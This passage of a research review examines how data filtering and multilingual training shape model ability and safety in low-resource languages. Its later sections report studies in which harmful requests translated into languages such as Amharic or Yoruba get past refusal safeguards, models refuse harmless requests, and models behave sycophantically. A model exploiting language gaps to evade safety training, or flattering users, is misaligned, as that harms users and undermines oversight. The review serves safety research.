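A quality filter can also narrow what a model learns even when all the captions are in English. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) compared training on 5 billion English image-caption pairs chosen by a filter with training on 5 billion random ones. Models trained on the filtered data did better on Western benchmarks and worse on tests of cultural diversity.

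### Pages in two languages

Text models could suffer differently, because removing a language from their data also removes most of the chance to learn it. Filters that keep only single-language pages cause a less obvious loss. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on English paired with French, German or Spanish. They then removed the documents that contained both languages, about 2% of the total, and trained the models again.

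The average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Answering questions across languages got up to 10% worse, while reasoning and language understanding changed by at most 4%.

The team then put back one kind of mixed page at a time. Pages with the same text in both languages, such as bilingual property listings and thesis abstracts, restored the score to 20.2, although they made up about 0.3% of all documents. Pages that switched between languages without translation were five times as common but raised it only to 12.4. A language filter with a strict confidence threshold could easily remove the useful pages, since a page that is half French and half English is not clearly in either language. The experiment included no low-resource language.

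### Better text or more text

Adding a second language to a model often makes it worse at the first, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2025) tested whether poor data in the second language causes this. All the models in the study had 1.3 billion parameters and used the same tokenizer.

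With ordinary web text from mC4, a model trained half on English and half on French scored 53.5% on English common-sense questions, compared with 56.3% for a model trained only on English. To control for quality, the team then used English text and its French translation, taking high-quality text from FineWeb-Edu and low-quality text from mC4.

When both halves of its training data were high-quality, the bilingual model came within 1% of the English-only model, even though it was trained on half as much English. Low-quality text caused a much larger drop, whether the model was bilingual or not. After 200,000 training steps, quality therefore explained most of the loss, but after only 30,000, the high-quality bilingual model was still 2% to 2.5% behind.

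These results apply to languages with plenty of text. In the long training runs, each language supplied about 100 billion tokens. Seto and colleagues calculate that keeping the best 10% without repeating any of it would require a pool of over 2 trillion tokens, so they left out low-resource languages.

The team also trained a quality classifier on English examples and used it to choose French text. Filtering FineWeb2 this way raised a French-only model's score on common-sense questions from 51.6% to 54.2%, consistent with the gains from English quality classifiers described above. In bilingual models, filtering also raised scores on French regional knowledge from 31.5% to 32.8%. A model trained on translated FineWeb-Edu scored only 29.6% on those questions, so replacing French pages with translated English reduced local knowledge, while filtering them did not.

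A larger study supports filtering each language with its own tools. For *ÜberWeb* (2026), DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, trained 3-billion-parameter models, each on English and one other language. Improving only the English half raised scores in 12 of 13 other languages, by an average of 3.9% relative to uncurated data. The exception was Bengali, which had the fewest documents. Improving both halves, with a separate pipeline for each language, raised scores by 16.9%. But the pipelines also used language models to rewrite text, so filtering accounts for only part of the gain.

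### Cleaning noisy text in smaller languages

A language with little good text has few examples for training a quality classifier. In *How Can Synthetic Data Improve Multilingual Language Model Pretraining?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the examples by machine-translating Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-like English articles written by a language model. Their method SynRank trains a fastText classifier to distinguish 10,000 of these translations from 10,000 noisy web pages, then adds the highest-scoring real pages to the good examples and retrains the classifier. A second method, SynTrans, uses no web pages and trains the language model directly on the translations.

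The team tested both methods in Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Turkish, Chinese and Swahili. They trained a separate 1.1-billion-parameter model on each version of the data, using 20 billion tokens per language (10 billion for Swahili). SynRank kept the same share of pages as an existing set of expert-written rules, from about 30% in Indonesian to 90% in Thai. The averages below are across all six languages.

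| Test (score from guessing) | Unfiltered | Expert rules | SynRank | SynTrans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect (50%) | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.1% | 55.9% |
| Choosing an ending (25%) | 32.0% | 32.8% | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| Easy science (25%) | 34.8% | 35.3% | 35.3% | 36.0% |
| Hard science (25%) | 23.8% | 24.5% | 24.6% | 26.0% |

SynRank did about as well as the rules without needing experts, but its gains over unfiltered text are small. On hard science questions, nearly all the models scored close to chance, and the gains in Thai and Vietnamese amount to about one question each. Zhu and colleagues report that SynRank improved scores on the endings test in five of the six languages, but their scores show an improvement in only three. The best evidence for the method is that Vietnamese scores on the science and endings tests rose as the filter became stricter, up to the point where it kept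 only the top 20% of pages.

Of the six languages, only Swahili is below the 0.1% line. SynRank removed about 60% of the Swahili pages, yet the average score on the four tests barely changed, from 35.2% to 35.3%. The expert rules lowered it to 34.6%. So a classifier can discard most of a noisy Swahili dataset without harming a small model, but this experiment doesn't show that the model benefits. The earlier FineWeb2 test, in which stricter language-confidence thresholds improved Swahili scores, is better evidence that filtering can help a low-resource language.

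Filters trained on labels from a language model can also work in languages the model doesn't officially support. Waldendorf, Haddow and colleagues showed this for translation training data in *Multilingual Data Filtering using Synthetic Data from Large Language Models* (2025).

### How few instruction examples are enough

Losing most of a language's instruction data may matter much less than losing its pretraining text. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) worked with PaLM 2, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages, and translated 4,640 English examples into 11 languages, including Hindi, Estonian and Swahili. In each language, an LLM judge compared each tuned model's answers with those of a model tuned on all 4,640 examples in that language. A score of 50 meant the two were equally good.

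Models tuned only on English could follow instructions in the 11 other languages. Replacing 40 of the English examples with examples in those languages, fewer than four per language, improved the results substantially. When the tuning data included only five of those languages, results improved in the other six too. A model tuned on an equal mix of all 12 languages, with under 400 examples in each, matched or beat the models tuned on a single language in 8 of the 12.

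*Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023) also found that tuning on a reduced multilingual dataset could work as well as tuning a separate model for each language. The M-DaQ result with 1,000 selected examples is consistent with this finding.

Cutting a language from about 770 examples to 86, as the unfair selector imagined earlier did, might therefore do little harm to general helpfulness, although these tests don't cover refusal of harmful requests. It would do much more harm if the pretraining data contained little of that language. Shaham and colleagues' main test languages were all among the 50 largest in PaLM 2's pretraining data.

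Basque is a harder test because Common Crawl has about a thousand times more English than Basque. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained 17 versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on different combinations of plain Basque text, Basque instructions and English instructions. About 1,680 Basque speakers compared the models' answers. Plain Basque text made the biggest difference, raising benchmark accuracy by up to 12 points when a model had no other Basque data. A 70-billion-parameter version came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Basque without training on any Basque instructions.

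*In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested a model trained on Basque text but not instruction-tuned. It scored 2.98 with only the request, 3.99 with a few worked examples in the prompt, and 4.57 after instruction tuning. The examples closed nearly two thirds of the gap, though the answers still had less depth than the tuned model's.

### Other causes of the gap

For some languages, the main problem is that the text was never written or crawled. Zhu and colleagues found only about 93 million tokens of Wolof, a West African language, in the unfiltered MADLAD-400 data. Models trained on this Wolof text did no better than guessing on a language-understanding test. A better filter couldn't fix that result, because there was too little text even before filtering.

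The Basque experiment shows how much a model can gain from more text, but not why Llama 3.1 had seen so little Basque. Meta's filters may have removed Basque pages, or its crawl may have missed them. Wang and colleagues' dataset had no quality or language filter, yet seven smaller languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Maori, together made up only 0.8% of the pairs. Repeating the available data to raise each language to 1% improved results in those languages and slightly lowered them in larger ones.

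As with M-RewardBench, errors in a translated benchmark can make a model look worse than it is. Comparing two models on the same test in the same language largely avoids this problem, because the same errors affect both scores. But a translated test may still favour a model trained on translated English. Translation can also damage the training data. SynTrans improved science scores but lowered the average cause-and-effect score by 2.2 points and the Vietnamese score by 7.8.

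Pouget and colleagues used the same tokenizer for all their models, as did Seto and colleagues, so tokenizers can't explain the differences between models within either study. But tokenizers could still affect comparisons between languages. Zhu and colleagues found that models trained on unfiltered text did better in languages with more web data, even with nearly equal token budgets, and concluded that text in smaller languages contains less general knowledge. But if a tokenizer splits Thai into more pieces than Indonesian, the same number of tokens contains less Thai text. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it covers only six languages and uses half as many tokens for Swahili.

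Limited model capacity is another possible cause, since many languages share the same parameters. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) attributes the curse of multilinguality partly to finite capacity and partly to giving too much weight to languages with poor data. Seto and colleagues kept model size fixed, so capacity can't explain the improvement they got from better text.

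A larger model doesn't necessarily help low-resource languages. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) compared the image region a model chose for an English label with the region it chose for the same label in another language, and scored their agreement from 0 to 1. The gap in agreement between high- and low-resource languages was 0.114 in the smaller model and 0.143 in the larger one. The larger model scored higher than the smaller one in Arabic and Chinese but lower in Basque and Luxembourgish. The two models also differed in design, so size may not fully explain these results.

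## Safety behaviour in low-resource languages

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, mostly using examples in English. Several open models from 2024 refuse such requests much less often in low-resource languages. Filtering could contribute by removing examples that teach refusal or text that teaches the language, but both may also have been scarce before filtering.

Measuring safety behaviour in a low-resource language requires two refusal rates, one for harmful requests and one for harmless ones. A model that barely understands Yoruba might refuse both at similar rates, so a high refusal rate for harmful requests would by itself be weak evidence that the model is safe.

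### Refusals in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues tested three open models in the 23 languages they had sorted by share of Common Crawl. Each model received 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language. The requests came from English datasets and were translated into the other languages with Google Translate. GPT-4o-mini classified each response as a refusal or not.

| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, high-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
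|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 0.9% | 13.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 1.1% | 9.8% |

Most of the drop comes between the medium and low tiers. The averages also hide large differences between the six low-resource languages. Each cell in the next table gives the refusal rate for harmful requests, followed by the rate for harmless ones.

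| Language | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 86.2% / 1.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 22.9% / 9.0% |
| Amharic | 72.7% / 14.4% | 9.8% / 7.0% | 4.4% / 5.4% |
| Burmese | 54.9% / 3.8% | 40.2% / 8.0% | 29.5% / 8.4% |
| Khmer | 74.3% / 5.4% | 44.8% / 5.2% | 31.1% / 7.0% |
| Sinhala | 67.0% / 5.8% | 40.9% / 4.8% | 41.4% / 11.6% |
| Yoruba | 66.6% / 30.4% | 20.8% / 9.8% | 43.5% / 39.8% |

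Swahili was the best of the six languages for Gemma and the second worst for Qwen, so the amount of text on the web doesn't determine the result by itself. Llama also refused only 57% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language. Qwen refused harmful requests about ten times as often in Yoruba as in Amharic, but this is little evidence of better safety in Yoruba, because in both languages it refused harmless requests at nearly the same rate as harmful ones.

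To check the judge, people labelled 600 answers in the six low-resource languages and agreed with it on 92.5%. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge had labelled an answer a refusal although it contained some of the requested content. The refusal rates in these languages are therefore probably slightly too high. The check didn't cover high-resource languages, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the tiers is also too small.

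Aziz and colleagues don't claim that a shortage of text causes the gap. Translating the requests back into English gave sentences close in meaning to the originals, but a translation can keep a request's meaning and still sound odd to a native speaker.

### A harm signal that is too weak

A model might answer a harmful request in Khmer because its internal activity contains no sign that the request is harmful, or because the sign is too weak to trigger a refusal. To tell these apart, Aziz and colleagues recorded each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests in the ten high-resource languages. They averaged the activity for each type of request and used the difference between the two averages to score how harmful the model registered requests to be in the other languages.

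The scale still largely ranked harmful requests above harmless ones in the low-resource languages. In most of the 23 languages, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, and even the weakest results were far better than chance. This measure is much like pairwise accuracy for a reward model. But harmful requests scored lower overall than in high-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the level at which the models usually refuse. Artificially strengthening the signal increased refusals, and the low-resource languages needed more strengthening than the others.

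This resembles a shift in a filter's scores. If a normally distributed harmfulness score alone decided refusals, a fall from 87.9% to 43.9% would mean harmful requests scored about 1.3 standard deviations lower.

A downward shift can't explain all of the results. It should leave refusals of harmless requests unchanged or make them rarer, but they rose from about 1% to 10%. Even without Yoruba, the average for low-resource languages was 6.5%. The models must also be distinguishing harmful from harmless requests less reliably, or refusing some requests because they don't understand them.

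Setting a separate threshold for each language helped. The team trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity in the high-resource languages, then adjusted its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. As the model answered, the method strengthened the harm signal if the classifier labelled the request harmful and removed it otherwise. The table shows the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

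| Model | Unmodified | Classifier without target-language examples | Classifier with 64 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |

With the target-language examples, the models refused 67.2% of harmful requests on average, up from 43.9%, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only about 3 points. Scores on general knowledge questions barely changed. For Llama, the high-resource threshold made the results worse, so the examples were essential.

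Recalibration raised Qwen's refusal rate in Amharic from 4.4% to only 32.2%. The classifier correctly labelled 83.6% of the harmful requests, but Qwen still answered most of the requests it had labelled correctly. For Gemma, by contrast, nearly all the remaining failures were requests that the classifier had missed.

The signal may be weaker still in other languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested a larger Qwen2.5 model, with 14 billion parameters. Separation here means the silhouette score between harmful and harmless requests, calculated with the same formula that LangGPS applies to languages.

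| Language | Harmful requests answered | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

A separation near zero means the two groups overlap heavily. This doesn't contradict Aziz and colleagues, because a silhouette score depends on all the differences between requests, including topic and wording. Two groups can overlap by that measure and still be easy to tell apart on a scale built to separate them. But the results suggest caution about extending the diagnosis to Bashkir or Tajik, which Aziz and colleagues didn't test.

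### Newer models and government tests

Newer and larger models seem to do better. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) put single harmful requests to seven commercial models from 2024 or 2025, in English and four African languages. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time. In a 2023 test, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers over 80% of the time in Swahili, though the conditions of that test may have been harder. Marx and Dunaiski used only 47 requests.

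A January 2026 test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was less encouraging. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports refusal rates of about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. The evidence is weak because the test used only 14 requests per language and worded the English ones more bluntly. The scoring also relied on English phrases such as "I cannot" to detect refusals, so it could count a refusal written in Hausa as a harmful answer.

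Vij and colleagues (2026) describe a larger joint test by government institutes, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. It covered two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Malay and Persian. The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) summarises some of the results. Of the five kinds of harm tested, the models' safeguards were weakest against deliberate attempts to get round them.

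In the same exercise, LLM judges and human experts also disagreed substantially in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese is a high-resource language, so automated safety scores can be unreliable in those languages too. Studies that rely on a single LLM judge, as most of those described here do, need human checks in each language.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten leading models on 6,000 prompts about caste, religion, gender, health and politics in 12 South Asian languages. Agreement between languages was only 12.8%. Low agreement means that a model's safety depends on the language of the prompt, but it doesn't mean that every smaller language fares worse, because small inconsistencies in many languages can also produce it. If agreement required the same verdict in all 12 languages, and each language independently had the usual verdict for 84%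 of prompts, all 12 would have it for only about 12% of prompts.

A company's new models don't improve on every measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also reports that output quality varies by language.

Like refusal, sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right, varies between languages. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a user's opinion and two fixed replies, one agreeing and one not, in 38 languages. They counted a model as sycophantic if it assigned the agreeing reply a higher average probability per token than the other.

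All six models were more sycophantic in Khmer, Lao, Burmese and two other languages that are almost absent from instruction data. The increase over high-resource languages ranged from 11.1 points for Llama 3.1 to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. The increase was no smaller on dangerous topics than on harmless ones. For Qwen2.5, it was 19.8 points on topics such as illegal activities and 18.2 on neutral topics.

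In a middle group of 14 languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M were about as sycophantic as in high-resource languages. Both models had more training in such languages, and Shah and colleagues conclude that training coverage matters more than model size. But their measure may exaggerate sycophancy in languages that a model processes very poorly. The model may select the reply with more predictable wording, and will look sycophantic if that is usually the agreeing one.

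### How far English safety training carries over

*All Languages Matter (2023)* found early evidence that English safety training carries over to other languages, though not well enough to replace safety training in those languages.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested this more directly in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They took two Llama 3.1 models that no longer refused reliably and retrained them to refuse, using preference tuning with examples in different sets of languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer. The larger languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The smaller ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

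| Safety training | Examples | 8B, larger languages | 8B, smaller languages | 70B, larger languages | 70B, smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

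Training on English examples alone removed most of the harmful answers in every group. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English isn't enough. The 70-billion-parameter model's results fit this conclusion, since after English-only training it still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. The smaller model's results are evidence against it, because training on all 12 languages produced more harmful answers in the smaller languages than training on English alone.

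Even for the larger model, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the choice of languages from that of the amount of data. The full set has 12 times as many examples as the English one, so a fair test would also need 34,668 examples in English. The test requests came from the same pipeline as the training examples, which probably made transfer look easier than it would be in practice. None of the six smaller languages is nearly as low-resource as Khmer or Yoruba. The paper calls Polish low-resource, while Aziz and colleagues place it in their high tier.

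Transfer also depends on the model. *Who Bridges Safety? (2026)* trained two models on safety examples in high-resource languages only. Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers to 1.16% of requests on one multilingual test. Qwen3 8B did so for 5.88% of requests on that test and 23.39% on another. Gemma also had the smallest drop in refusals in the 23-language study, which suggests that some models represent languages in a way that helps safety training transfer between them.

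### Pretraining or safety training

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) found in *The Language Barrier* that adding examples in the target language, the obvious remedy when English examples don't carry over well enough, helped surprisingly little. They first tested GPT-4, which gave harmful answers to 25% to 38% of malicious requests in nine low-resource languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Maori, and to at most 2% in nine high-resource ones. These percentages leave out irrelevant answers, which made up 18% to 35% of answers in the low-resource languages.

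They then translated safety examples and preference data from English into several languages and trained Llama 2 7B on equal amounts in each. The table shows the harmful rates in five high-resource languages and in Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu.

| Version of Llama 2 | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Trained on safety examples | 57.4% | 70.6% |
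| Then trained with a reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

The gap between high-resource and low-resource languages was small before safety training and grew afterwards. Equal amounts of data cut the harmful rate by 20 points in high-resource languages but only about 10 in low-resource ones. The reward model then undid much of the gain. It ranked 63% of answer pairs correctly in high-resource languages but only 49% in low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing, so it provided no useful training signal in the low-resource languages.

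Shen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is in pretraining, because the model had seen too little text in these languages to learn from the safety examples. To test this, they gave the same safety training to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than ordinary Llama 2's in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the extra text did not narrow the gap between them.

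Poor translation may explain part of the result. The team used a fairly small model to translate the training examples, test requests and answers, and it probably made more mistakes in Kamba than in Spanish. If so, the two groups' data differed in quality even though the amounts were equal.

After training on safety examples, only 38% of Llama 2's answers in high-resource languages and 28% in low-resource ones were relevant, so the harmful rates, which count only relevant answers, cover a minority of its answers. Among all answers in low-resource languages, roughly 20% were harmful both before and after this training.

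Aziz and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining isn't always the limiting factor. Their models had already learned a usable harm signal in Swahili and Khmer, and 64 examples were enough to improve how the models used it. The two studies can both be right, because recalibration can help only if a model already represents the language to some degree, and Llama 2 is an older model with little multilingual ability.

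### From discarded data to weaker refusals

Filtering produces the safety gap only if a filter discards useful data in a low-resource language, this leaves the model with fewer safety examples in that language, and having fewer examples makes the model refuse less often.

Some filters discard good text in low-resource languages, while others keep or even favour it. Developers seldom publish enough to tell which happened with a particular model. According to Anthropic's card, for example, the company used deduplication and classification to filter its training data, but the card's description of that data gives no figures by language.

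The second step is weaker, because a filter can't remove examples that nobody wrote. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap between English and other languages was growing. Even large languages other than English received little attention, and researchers rarely studied a non-English language on its own. Khmer and Yoruba therefore probably have too few safety examples before any filter runs.

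Developers do filter safety data when they generate it automatically. Krasnodębska and colleagues produced over 100,000 candidate requests in each of their 12 languages. They used a language identifier to remove text in the wrong language and safety classifiers to check the requests and answers. Just over 4,000 pairs of requests and answers per language remained. A poor classifier could easily have removed more good examples in Latvian than in English, but the team balanced the final dataset so that every language had the same number of training examples.

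General instruction filters could also remove safety examples by accident. Suppose 5% of the 770 examples in the earlier illustration, or about 38, teach refusal. An unfair selector that keeps only 86 examples overall would keep about four of the refusal examples. Whether that matters depends on how well refusal carries over from English.

The evidence on the third step is mixed. Leaving out the six smaller languages made the 70-billion-parameter Llama less safe in those languages, but it also halved the training data. The same change made the smaller Llama slightly safer. Shen and colleagues found that adding examples in low-resource languages brought only modest gains.

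Filtering could instead weaken refusals by removing ordinary pretraining text, which would leave the model with a poorer understanding of the language and a weaker harm signal. The link between training coverage and sycophancy fits this explanation, but a simple lack of text could also account for the link, and the ALMA test doesn't support the filtering explanation. Adding text in a language can also make a model less safe. In one of the 50 studies reviewed in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), further training on harmless data in a new language weakened a model's existing safeguards.

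Some filters make models safer. In a Hindi study that Lemofouet and colleagues describe, 40,000 filtered preference examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another study, researchers trained multilingual models to copy refusals from an OpenAI model. Without filtering, this made the models up to 16.6 points more vulnerable to jailbreaks, because some of the refusals were ambiguous. Removing those refusals reduced the increase. A filter that is too lenient in a low-resource language could therefore harm safety by keeping examples it should remove, as could happen with the reward models that accepted more bad answers in Ukrainian than in English.

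None of the studies discussed here filters safety data in a low-resource language and then measures how often the model refuses. A direct test would be to train the same model on three versions of a multilingual safety dataset: the full set, one filtered with a global threshold, and one with as many examples removed at random from each language as the filter removed. Comparing the models trained on the last two versions would separate the effect of the filter's choices from the effect of having less data. Native speakers would need to check refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.
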